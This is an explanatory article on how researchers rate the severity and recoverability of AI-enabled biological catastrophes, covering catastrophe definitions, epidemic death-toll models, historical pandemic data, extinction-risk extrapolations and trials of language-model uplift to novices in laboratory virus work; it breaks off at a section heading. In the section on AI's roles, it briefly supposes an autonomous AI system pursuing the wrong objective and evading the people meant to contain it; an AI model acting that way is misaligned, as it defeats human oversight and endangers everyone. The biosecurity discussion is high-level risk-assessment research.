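# Rating the severity and recoverability of AI-enabled biological catastrophes

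## What severity and recoverability mean

Researchers who assess AI-enabled biological catastrophes try to estimate how much harm a pandemic or other biological disaster could do if someone used AI to help cause it, and whether humanity could recover. Governments and AI developers use these estimates when deciding how much effort a risk deserves. Nearly all of this work concerns events larger than any on record, and it draws on epidemiology, forecasting, the history of plagues and the study of societal collapse.

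Two pandemics could each kill a billion people, about one person in eight, but differ in whether society recovers. After the first, farms, hospitals and power stations keep running with fewer staff, and the population starts to grow again. At 1% a year, it grows from seven billion to eight billion in about 13 years. After the second, governments fail, trade in fuel and fertiliser stops, and the survivors' descendants never rebuild what was lost. A rating based only on deaths puts both pandemics in the same class, although the second also impoverishes every later generation.

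Three quantities distinguish such cases. Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens, and assessors usually measure it in deaths, money or the share of a population lost. Recoverability is whether, and how fast, the survivors could restore population and civilization. Probability is the chance that the event happens within a stated period, such as a year or a century. Severity doesn't depend on probability, so a very severe event can also be very unlikely.

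Terms vary between sources. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* uses "severity" only for the kind of impact and "scale" for the number of people affected. *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* uses three dimensions (scope, magnitude and duration), of which duration is closest to recoverability.

Judging recovery also requires a baseline. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe. They divide resilience into robustness (limiting the immediate harm), recovery (restoring essential functions soon enough to be useful) and adaptation (reorganising while keeping core capabilities). They would measure resilience against either the situation before the event or the minimum that people need to survive. A world with half of today's electricity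 and a secure food supply would meet the survival baseline but not the pre-event one.

### Disruption, collapse and extinction

COVID-19 is a recent example of global disruption. According to *For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' moral reasons to prevent biological catastrophes, worldwide excess mortality in 2020–2021 was around 15 million, or roughly 0.2% of humanity. The economic losses were also global, but states kept governing and food still reached shops. Societal collapse, by contrast, is a lasting loss of the institutions and services a large population depends on. It is unrecoverable if the survivors never regain an advanced civilization. Extinction means nobody is left. Researchers use the wider term "existential catastrophe" for extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

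Each of these outcomes can occur without the next. *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a 2020 profile by Gregory Lewis for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, uses an estimate that the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population. The Black Death profoundly affected European history, but Lewis found no past plague that did lasting damage to global civilization on the scale that concerned him.

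The Americas after 1500 came much closer to collapse. Mexico's native population fell by about 80% over the sixteenth century, partly because of successive epidemics, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a loss of 98% among the Western Abenaki of North America, but descendants of these peoples are alive today. The case is a poor guide to whether humanity could recover from a worldwide collapse, because conquest accompanied the disease and the rest of the world stayed populated.

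Anyone who predicts extinction has to argue further that intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. They ask for separate evidence at every step from the first failure to the final outcome. They estimate no probabilities, so their scheme helps to sort claims but cannot test them by itself.

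The outcomes also need not occur in order. A disease could in principle kill everyone without a long collapse first. Collapse can also add to the death toll. Jehn and colleagues describe how a pandemic could take workers away from critical industries, break supply chains and cause famine, raising total deaths far above those from the disease itself.

### The Johns Hopkins definition

Many researchers call a biological event of this size a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR). The first working definition appears in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017).

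The first concerns the event's origin in biological agents, which may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or be deliberately made and released. An attack planned with the help of AI would count as deliberate release. The definition covers more than pandemics, and the Center's examples include artificial organisms and threats to food supplies.

The definition also requires an event that "could lead to sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". The adjectives refer to speed, size and reach. The word "could" means that an outbreak may qualify even if people stop it in time.

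The disaster must also be one that governments, international bodies and the private sector could not control even by acting together. Whether a disaster qualifies therefore depends on the defences available at the time. A disease that would have qualified in 1900 might not qualify now if a good vaccine exists. The definition can also be hard to apply early in an event. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist whose comment the Center published with the definition, thought there was a good chance that people would fail to recognise the scale of an event that went on to kill 100 million.

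The last element is the harm that the event would cause if left unchecked: great suffering, loss of life, and sustained damage to governments, international relationships, economies, societal stability or global security. The damage need only affect one of those five. "Sustained" is the only word that concerns recoverability, and it is much weaker than "permanent".

The definition therefore requires neither extinction nor a fixed number of deaths. ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk by Any Other Name*, a trade-press summary, reports that the Center also had other harms in mind, such as infertility. It adds that HIV/AIDS might qualify, depending on one's perspective, while the 2009 influenza pandemic would not. Simonsen and Viboud's *Pandemics, Severity, and Context* names the 1918 influenza as the most recent global event that meets the definition. That pandemic killed 50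 to 100 million people, 2.5% to 5% of humanity, but civilization continued.

Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, welcomed the Center's attempt but objected to the word "sudden". Several successive small outbreaks might add up to a catastrophe even if none would qualify alone, and gradual damage to a population's health or genes might also amount to one. They agreed with the Center that deaths should not be the only measure, and doubted that deaths are even the best one. A disease that disables people for years, and keeps others busy caring for them, could do more lasting damage to an economy than one that kills. They also noted that the Center had not firmly classified past or possible future events.

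Other writers define the term more narrowly. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, reserve it for events of tremendous scale that could severely damage human civilization and might endanger its long-term survival. By their account, COVID-19 does not qualify. Lewis, in the 80,000 Hours profile, offers the death of 10% of humanity as a rough sign that an event has begun to threaten civilization. He excludes antimicrobial resistance, the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure, because humanity survived most of its past without antibiotics. He does so even though one worst-case model projects that resistance would kill 100 million people over 35 years.

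The disagreement is largely about purpose. The Johns Hopkins wording suits a health ministry, which needs to know what events would overwhelm its defences. It covers too many events for someone concerned mainly with the long-run future, who needs to identify those from which people might never recover.

### Two numerical thresholds

Forecasters need an outcome that a third party could check. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 participants about catastrophic risks in a forecasting tournament. Williams and the institute later described the biological results. In the tournament, a catastrophe kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction means a fall in world population to below 5,000.

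*The Challenge of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Connell, 2017) takes the 10% figure from a 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. Jehn and colleagues call it the most common reading of "global catastrophe". It is still a convention, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a threshold of 100 million deaths, little more than 1% of today's world population.

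With about eight billion people alive, the 10% threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. The 1918 influenza falls below it. Even the Black Death might not meet it, because its deaths were spread over about two decades and the threshold counts only deaths within five years. The threshold leaves out disability, infertility and slow attrition. It also leaves out what happens to the survivors, so it doesn't distinguish between the two imagined billion-death pandemics, which both meet it.

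The 5,000-person threshold has the opposite fault of counting only the people who remain, without regard to their age, health, location or skills. A world with 4,000 people would count as extinct even though the species had survived and might grow again. If 50,000 elderly or infertile people were left, scattered over several continents, that would not count as extinction, though humanity could soon die out. Neither threshold marks the point at which society collapses, and the range between them runs from 7.2 billion survivors down to 5,000. Williams cautions that other published estimates use still other outcomes, such as a population decline of more than 95% or an "existential catastrophe", which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

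### The terms of an epidemic

Estimates of an epidemic's death toll use three main numbers. The basic reproduction number (R0) is the average number of people one case infects in a population with no immunity. If R0 is 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, as long as nearly everyone is susceptible and nobody changes their behaviour. The attack rate is the share of a population that catches the infection during the epidemic. The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. The case fatality ratio is the share of identified cases who die, so it tends to be higher than the infection fatality rate when mild infections go unnoticed.

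R0 describes how readily a disease spreads at the outset. The number of deaths then follows from the other two figures:

deaths = population × attack rate × infection fatality rate

If half of the world's eight billion people caught a disease and 1% of those infected died, the death toll would be 40 million. That is 0.5% of humanity, or one-twentieth of the 10% threshold.

A disease can rate high on one measure and low on another. Without treatment, rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, but it rarely spreads between people. Chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population but seldom kills. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no existing disease combines the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to countermeasures and global reach.

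All these figures depend on society as well as the pathogen, because crowding, medical care and public trust can change how many people catch a disease and how many die of it. Barbeschi, in *A Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Is Not Just About Biology*, treats such catastrophes as a product of both biology and global society. Palmer and colleagues warn that weak public health systems could turn a manageable outbreak into a catastrophic one.

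### Three roles for AI

AI could enable a biological catastrophe in three ways. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, could advise a person who wants to do harm, though that person would still have to carry out the plan. Assessors call the resulting increase in the person's ability to cause harm "uplift". A chatbot might bring a novice closer to what experts can already do. A biological design tool, a more specialised model trained on biological data to predict or generate molecules, sequences or genomes, might extend what experts can do. An AI system might also act on its own, pursuing a goal through many steps that no person directs.

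The roles can overlap, since an autonomous system could use a design tool at a person's request, but Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human misuse from autonomous action because the failures differ. Misuse may begin with a system that has little autonomy and works exactly as its developers intended, whereas an autonomous catastrophe would involve a system that pursued the wrong objective and evaded the people meant to contain it.

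The distinction also affects what forecasts measure. The 2022 tournament had questions about biological attacks by states and by non-state actors, which it defined as individuals, groups or organisations. An AI system that released a pathogen on its own initiative might fit neither category. Williams suggests this as one possible reason why experts gave higher estimates of overall risk than the other forecasters but roughly agreed with them on the specific routes in the questions.

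Whatever role AI plays, an assessor must follow the same steps to rate a scenario. The first is to estimate deaths, both from the disease and from whatever the disease disrupts. The second is to judge whether enough people survive in the right places to sustain the species. The third is to judge whether society holds, fails and recovers, or fails permanently. The assessor must also judge how probable the scenario is, and finally choose a rule that combines these judgements into one rating. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. For example, a death toll that omits famine overstates the number of survivors and makes society look sturdier than it would be.

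## Estimating how many people would die

To estimate deaths from the disease itself, an assessor needs an attack rate and an infection fatality rate. The fatality rate has to come from observation or an assumption. Epidemiologists can calculate the attack rate from R0 if they assume that the epidemic runs its course and nobody acts to stop it.

### A model of an uncontrolled epidemic

The calculation uses the final-size equation, where z is the attack rate and exp is the exponential function:

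z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

Suppose that a share z of the population has caught the disease by the end of the epidemic. Each of them had, on average, R0 contacts that would infect a susceptible person, so the average member of the population was exposed R0 × z times. If these exposures happen at random, the chance of having none is exp(−R0 × z). The people who had none are the ones who never caught the disease, and they make up 1 − z of the population, so 1 − z = exp(−R0 × z).

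Because z appears on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is repeated substitution. With an R0 of 3 and a first guess of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.933. Substituting 0.933 gives 0.939, and the value soon settles at about 0.94.

In a world of 8.2 billion people, an attack rate of 94% means about 7.7 billion infections. A fatality rate of 1% then gives about 77 million deaths, and a rate of 50% gives about 3.9 billion. To kill 10% of humanity, or 820 million people, the disease would need a fatality rate of about 10.6%.

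| R0 | Attack rate | Deaths at a 1% fatality rate | Fatality rate at which 10% of humanity dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 48 million | 17.2% |
| 2 | 80% | 65 million | 12.6% |
| 3 | 94% | 77 million | 10.6% |
| 5 | 99% | 81 million | 10.1% |

Above an R0 of about 3, greater transmissibility hardly changes the death toll, since nearly everyone catches the disease anyway. Deaths rise in proportion to the fatality rate, so most of the uncertainty about the death toll of a very bad pandemic comes from that rate. Even with a fatality rate of 100% and an R0 of 3, about 490 million people would never catch the disease, according to the equation.

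The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, nobody is immune at the start, nobody changes their behaviour, and there is no vaccine or treatment. Real epidemics depart from all of these assumptions.

Uneven mixing usually lowers the attack rate. People with many contacts tend to catch a disease early, and once they are immune or dead, the infection has to spread among people with fewer contacts. Some remote communities may escape infection altogether. However, *Population isolation predicts the severity of historical human epidemics* links isolation to more severe epidemics. The likely reason is that isolated people have had less contact with infectious diseases and so remain more susceptible to them.

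The Faroe Islands provide a rough check on the equation. According to Time magazine, a carpenter brought measles there from Copenhagen in 1846, after more than 60 years without the virus. Over five months, 6,100 of the 7,900 inhabitants fell ill and more than 100 died. The attack rate was therefore 77%, and a little under 2% of the sick died. Epidemiologists usually put the R0 of measles above 10, and at such values the equation predicts that practically everyone falls ill. Immunity among the oldest islanders, or villages that kept visitors away, could explain why fewer did. Even on small islands with little immunity, the equation's result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

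Changes in behaviour can make a much larger difference. If people halved their infectious contacts for the whole epidemic, an R0 of 3 would become an effective 1.5, and deaths at a 1% fatality rate would fall from 77 million to 48 million. If they cut contacts by more than two-thirds and kept it up, the disease could not sustain itself. Temporary restrictions do less. With an R0 of 3, cases start to fall once two-thirds of the population has had the disease, but people who are infectious at that point still infect others, which raises the final attack rate to 94%. Well-timed restrictions can prevent much of this overshoot. Otherwise they mainly delay infections, which saves lives if the delay lasts until a vaccine arrives or keeps hospitals from overflowing.

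A vaccine that fully protected half the world before the epidemic began would reduce the attack rate to about 29% and deaths in the same example to about 24 million. It would protect the vaccinated directly and everyone else indirectly, because fewer people could catch and spread the disease. A vaccine introduced halfway through the epidemic would save fewer people. Treatment instead lowers the fatality rate, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that treating symptoms can lower it dramatically even when no specific drug exists.

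The fatality rate can also rise during an epidemic, as hospitals fill and staff fall ill. A single rate doesn't reflect this change or the differences between age groups. Most of the corrections lower the estimated death toll, but an assessor who applies a fatality rate from a well-run hospital to a catastrophe in which no hospital beds are available will underestimate the toll.

### Death tolls from past pandemics

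Past epidemics give some idea of which values are realistic, although their death tolls are much less certain than they appear in textbooks. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects low and high estimates for 72 epidemics between 429 BC and 2020. Much of its material comes from online compilations, including Wikipedia's list of epidemics, so the ranges show how far published estimates differ and aren't statistical confidence intervals. The table below uses these ranges for the older events and, for Covid-19, the excess mortality of about 15 million given earlier.

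| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of world population at the time | Same share of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 75–200 million | 19–51% | 1.6–4.2 billion |
| Smallpox in Mexico, 1520 | 5–8 million | 1.1–1.7% | 90–140 million |
| Cocoliztli in Mexico, 1545–1548 | 5–15 million | 1.1–3.3% | 90–270 million |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 0.9–5% | 70–430 million |
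| Covid-19, 2020–2021 | about 15 million | 0.2% | about 16 million |

Estimates of the Black Death's death toll vary even more than its row in the table suggests. 80,000 Hours puts the toll at 10% of humanity, about half the lowest share in the table. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say only that the plague killed over 25% of Europeans. The difference between a tenth and half of humanity matters greatly to anyone who uses the Black Death to judge what a natural disease can do. Later research cannot fully settle the question, because most of the world kept no count of its dead.

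The pestilence known in Nahuatl as cocoliztli returned to Mexico in 1576 and killed another 2 to 2.5 million people. The cocoliztli epidemics and the smallpox of 1520 together killed between 12 and 25 million. That is a small share of humanity, but the losses within particular peoples are the highest on record. Besides the Western Abenaki, Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses of 86% among the Massachusett and 95% among the Quiripi-Unquachog, and they link such collapses to several diseases arriving together in populations without immunity. Conquest also contributed to the losses, so the figures don't give a fatality rate for any one infection.

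The high estimate of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic is almost six times the low one. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses 32 million deaths, from a range of 20 to 100 million. Sources also differ on the world population used to calculate the share who died. Cirillo and Taleb use 2.3 billion, whereas the figures in Marani and colleagues imply about 1.9 billion, which is the number used for the table's percentages.

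Estimates of the Covid-19 death toll vary widely despite good records. Marani and colleagues counted 3.5 million reported deaths in the first 72 weeks, or about 2.5 million a year. Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what would normally be expected, was about 7.5 million a year over 2020 and 2021. That is about three times as high, though the periods differ a little. It includes people who died without being tested and people who died because the pandemic disrupted other care. Both figures also reflect efforts to control the epidemic. Marani and colleagues cite modelling in which uncontrolled spread would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries.

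### Extrapolating to larger events

Past pandemics can also suggest how often larger ones might occur. But epidemic deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. In Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics, the median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly two-fifths of the deaths. A few quiet decades are therefore weak evidence about the worst case. According to *Global health 2050*, at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks occurred between 1918 and Covid-19, and all were far less deadly than Covid-19.

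Statisticians often describe such data with a power law, in which the probability that an event kills more than x people is proportional to x^−α, where α is a positive number called the tail exponent. If α is 0.5, an event ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. When α is below 1, deaths increase faster than events become rarer, so each larger class of event adds more to the average death toll than the class below it, and the average is infinite if the power law holds for events of any size.

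Marani and colleagues fitted such a curve to 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They knew the number of deaths and the duration for 182 of these. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and they had only dates for the remaining 105. They excluded epidemics after 1945 and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, because they wanted to describe diseases that spread without medical control. They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is deaths divided by world population and by duration in years. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

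Their data fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that becomes a power law at high values, with α of about 0.71. The shape held when they randomly changed each historical figure by up to 50%. They combined the curve with the number of epidemics that began each year, which varied ninefold over the period. At the 2000–2019 rate, an epidemic at least as intense as that of 1918 should occur about once every 400 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. Around 1918, the expected gap was 91 years because new epidemics were more frequent. If environmental change tripled the current rate at which diseases emerge, the gap would fall to 127 years.

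An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity over five years would have an intensity of 20 per thousand per year. Extending the same curve to that intensity gives roughly one such epidemic every thousand years. However, Marani and colleagues observed no epidemic that intense, and their narrow confidence interval covers only errors in the historical figures, not the possibility that the curve changes shape beyond the data.

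Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the 35% of their 72 epidemics that had killed more than about 200,000 people. They found α to be about 0.62, again low enough to imply an infinite average, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than are alive. They therefore rescaled the death counts so that the world population, then 7.7 billion, corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve on the new scale, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the cutoff, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. In their view, the historical average understates the risk because the worst possible events haven't happened yet.

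They tested the result by changing each death toll by up to 20% and by removing up to seven epidemics at random, and the average stayed apparently infinite. A 20% change is small compared with their own ranges, which for the 1918 pandemic extend about 70% either side of the middle, but they report that the finding also holds for the low and high estimates. Covid-19 is listed with only 133,500 deaths because the pandemic had just begun, so it fell below the cutoff. With 15 million deaths, it would have been the sixth-largest event in the list.

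Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and was more cautious. He fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. This distribution is heavy-tailed too, but its average is finite. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from it, they showed the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as evidence of a power law. A power law was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, but the log-normal fitted significantly better across the full range. The power law's exponent also kept changing with the cutoff, as one would expect if the data were log-normal.

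This dispute affects a rating much less than the statistical error in Cirillo and Taleb's own fit does. Their published parameters imply that about 1 in 230 epidemics with over 1,000 deaths would kill more than 820 million people, while Corral's imply about 1 in 340. Moving Cirillo and Taleb's tail parameter by one standard error in either direction, with the other parameter held fixed, gives a range from 1 in 90 to 1 in 1,300. There have been too few large epidemics to estimate the chance of an extreme one to better than about a factor of ten.

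Cirillo and Taleb argue from the heavy tail of pandemic death tolls that epidemiological models like the one behind the final-size equation should never guide precautionary decisions, because small errors in the inputs compound and a single "expected" result does not show the extremes. The objection is sound against a planner who picks one R0 and one fatality rate and prepares for nothing worse. It is weaker when an assessor uses the equation to estimate how many people would die at a stated fatality rate, which no record of past tolls can show.

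### From power laws to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took the method furthest, using it to estimate the risk of extinction in a model they called a "naive power law extrapolation". They used data on attacks and wars rather than natural epidemics. Earlier research had estimated the exponent for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons at about 0.5. If one attack happens each year, the chance that it kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power −0.5, or about 0.000014. They then assumed that 10% of attacks that deadly would lead to extinction, through the breakdown of society or other knock-on effects. This gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million, or 0.014% per century.

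For war, they used 97 conflicts between 1820 and 1997 and an exponent of 0.41, which makes about 1 war in 10,000 deadly enough to kill 5 billion people. A new war began roughly every two years. They assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in 10% of these extreme cases and that 10% of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 5 in 10 million per year, or 0.005% per century.

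The estimate is very sensitive to the exponent. If the exponent for terrorism were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimated risk would be about nine times lower, and at 0.4 it would be about nine times higher. The formula also has no upper limit on deaths, so about four-fifths of the probability it assigns to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people belongs to attacks that kill more than 8.2 billion, which is more people than exist. One could read those cases as everyone dying, but then the separate 10% chance of extinction would make little sense.

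Extrapolating from known attacks to billions of deaths is a larger step still. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, so the curve has to hold across about nine more powers of ten. Lewis, in the 80,000 Hours profile, considers this extrapolation the main source of uncertainty because other factors may shape the distribution at that scale. He also suspects that the estimates may be too low because they don't account for worsening trends in technology. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their figures as order-of-magnitude guesses for comparing policies, and the figures aren't reliable enough for much else. In particular, the 10% chance of extinction is an assumption, and it affects the results as much as any of the data do.

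### What humanity's survival can show

People have lived with infectious disease for some 200,000 years without dying out, which seems to be evidence that natural pandemics rarely threaten the species. If the chance of extinction had been 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses this kind of reasoning to put a ceiling on estimates of extinction risk from all natural causes combined.

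Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that analysts have drawn too much comfort from the near absence of enormous pandemics. One reason is a selection effect called the "anthropic shadow". If a plague had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so surviving observers will always find a record without human extinction, however dangerous the world was. He also argues that the underlying causes of pandemics change over time, so past rates may not apply today.

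Despite the selection argument, the historical frequency remains a fair guide to the true rate. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, considers events that each have a 10% chance of permanently ending life on Earth. The probability that n such events occur and life survives them all is the ordinary probability of n events multiplied by 0.9 to the power n. That factor is the same whether such events are common or rare, so it cancels out of a comparison between the two hypotheses. Survivors do tend to see fewer events than the true rate would produce, but survival itself is evidence for a low rate, and Thomas finds that the two effects offset each other.

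His answer doesn't address Manheim's point about changing causes. The ninefold variation that Marani and colleagues found supports that point. A traveller can now carry an infection between continents within a day, which was impossible for most of those 200,000 years. Medicine has also improved, so it isn't obvious whether the overall risk has risen or fallen. Humanity also survived the Black Death, so its survival can't show that a disease killing a third of the population is unlikely. Its survival also provides no evidence about pathogens that people make deliberately, with or without AI.

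### Whether a very lethal disease must spread poorly

A common reason for doubting the highest death tolls is that a disease that kills its hosts quickly has little time to spread. Evolutionary biologists call this idea the trade-off hypothesis. In its simplest form, R0 is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease multiplied by how long that person is infectious. A strain that multiplies faster in the body may infect more people per day but also kill its host sooner.

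A hypothetical mild strain that infects 0.1 people per day for 12 days has an R0 of 1.2. A moderate strain that infects 0.3 per day for 10 days has an R0 of 3, and a severe strain that infects 0.5 per day for 4 days has an R0 of 2. Over many rounds of infection, the moderate strain becomes the most common. Selection thus favours whatever level of harm produces the most new infections, which is usually neither the highest nor zero. The popular belief that diseases always become milder with time doesn't follow from the theory.

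The record doesn't support that belief either. The virulent smallpox that ravaged Indigenous peoples in the Americas is less than 500 years old and evolved from an older, less virulent variant, according to the *Maclean's* article *The more we learn about pathogens, the clearer it becomes that we'll never escape them*. The trade-off also doesn't always protect the host species. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite several amphibians and a species of rat on Christmas Island that disease drove to extinction, but stress that such cases are rare.

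The hypothesis still gives some reassurance about natural pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider evolution unlikely to produce a pathogen that is extreme in every respect at once. An engineered agent is different because the theory describes how selection changes a pathogen over many generations and does not limit the traits it can start with. Lewis points out that evolution favours reproductive fitness rather than the greatest possible damage to another species, whereas a person who wanted to cause harm could aim for damage directly. Selection in human populations would not yet have acted on such a pathogen when it was released.

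The trade-off between lethality and transmissibility still matters to someone designing a pathogen. R0 works the same way for every pathogen, whatever its origin, and a host's early death still prevents later infections. Biology may impose other limits that nobody has identified yet. Frightened people also avoid one another, so a visibly lethal outbreak tends to provoke a stronger response than a mild one. These are reasons to think that a highly lethal and highly transmissible agent would be hard to produce and might spread less well than its maker hoped, but they don't prove that such an agent is impossible.

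Natural selection would begin to act on the pathogen after release, though perhaps too late for most victims. If each case infected three others and nothing slowed the spread, 21 rounds of transmission would be enough to reach 8.2 billion people. To make much difference to the first wave, a milder variant would have to arise early in that sequence and spread faster than the original. Control measures that slowed the epidemic would give both milder and more dangerous variants more time to arise and spread.

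A milder variant could also protect people by leaving them immune. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a model by University of Oxford researchers in which travel spreads mild outbreaks between populations, making the whole population more resistant to deadlier related strains. The researchers also note that many historical pandemics came after pathogens evolved to be more virulent. Immunity to a mild strain protects against a lethal one only if the two are similar enough, so people would have little protection against an agent unlike anything already in circulation. An assessor therefore has little reason to lower the assumed fatality rate of a first wave on evolutionary grounds alone. The rate may well change during an epidemic that lasts for years, but the theory doesn't predict whether it will fall or rise.

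## How AI could change the worst case

AI could make biological catastrophes worse in two ways that ratings often merge. It could help more people succeed with existing agents, which would make attacks more frequent. It could also help someone create an agent worse than any known one, which would raise the largest death toll a single event could cause.

Suppose one group a year attempts an attack with a known agent, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills a million people. On average, 10,000 people die each year. If AI doubles the success rate, the average doubles to 20,000, but the worst event still kills a million. Now suppose the success rate stays at 1%, but one success in a hundred involves a new agent that kills a billion people. The average rises to about 110,000 deaths a year, and the worst event is a thousand times deadlier.

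More frequent attacks can also make the worst one deadlier if death tolls follow a power law. With the exponent of 0.5 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, an attack four times as deadly is half as common. Doubling the number of attacks would therefore make the deadliest attack in a typical century about four times as deadly, even with the same agents. The death toll still can't exceed the worst that existing agents can do, and only a new or altered agent could raise that limit.

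An altered version of a known pathogen falls between the two effects. In the earlier example, a vaccine that protected half the world cut deaths from 77 million to 24 million. A variant that escaped the vaccine completely would bring the toll back to 77 million, even if it spread no faster than the original and killed no larger a share of the people it infected.

The two effects also involve different people. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, distinguishes untrained users, who would most likely turn to existing pathogens and toxins, from organisations and states that already have laboratories and scientists. The experts it cites consider the second group the more immediate risk. One of them, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, says that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise but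 doesn't remove the need for it. Studies of novices are therefore mainly useful for estimating frequency, while studies of biological design tools are mainly useful for estimating the ceiling.

### The laboratory trial of novices

Language models clearly help novices with biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with access to language models to novices with only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets with expert results.

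*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether good scores on a computer carry over to laboratory work. Few studies had tested this before, according to the paper, which cites the International AI Safety Report 2026. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, alone and without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

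The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, a basic laboratory skill (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before failing.

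Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

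The trial was better at ruling out a very large effect than at detecting a moderate one. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at such rates means nearly double the success rate. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, reports signs of a modest effect and "some confidence" that there was no large one.

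The trial was easier than a real attack would be in some respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. It was harder in others, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside their sessions and could not ask another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

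The models are also out of date. Most participants' work took place before GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and no public randomized trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. When trials take this long, developers will usually have replaced the models by the time the results are published.

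### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a new analysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak et al., 2026). They compared participants' laboratory notebooks to their conversations with the models, focusing on one core task in which participants had to settle on a plan at the computer before starting the practical work.

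The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked. The original figures suggested that 56 had chosen correctly, but many of them went on to use the wrong materials or method, often after the models gave them bad advice. Twelve people completed the task. That is 21% of the 56, which looked like a failure of practical skill, but 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan.

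Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If better advice had given all of them a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who chose well, about 25 would have completed the task. The true number would probably have been lower, because those 29 may also have been more capable in the laboratory. This was one of three tasks each participant had to complete.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials could show a larger effect. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested how many novices succeed with the improved advice.

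### The dispute over tacit knowledge

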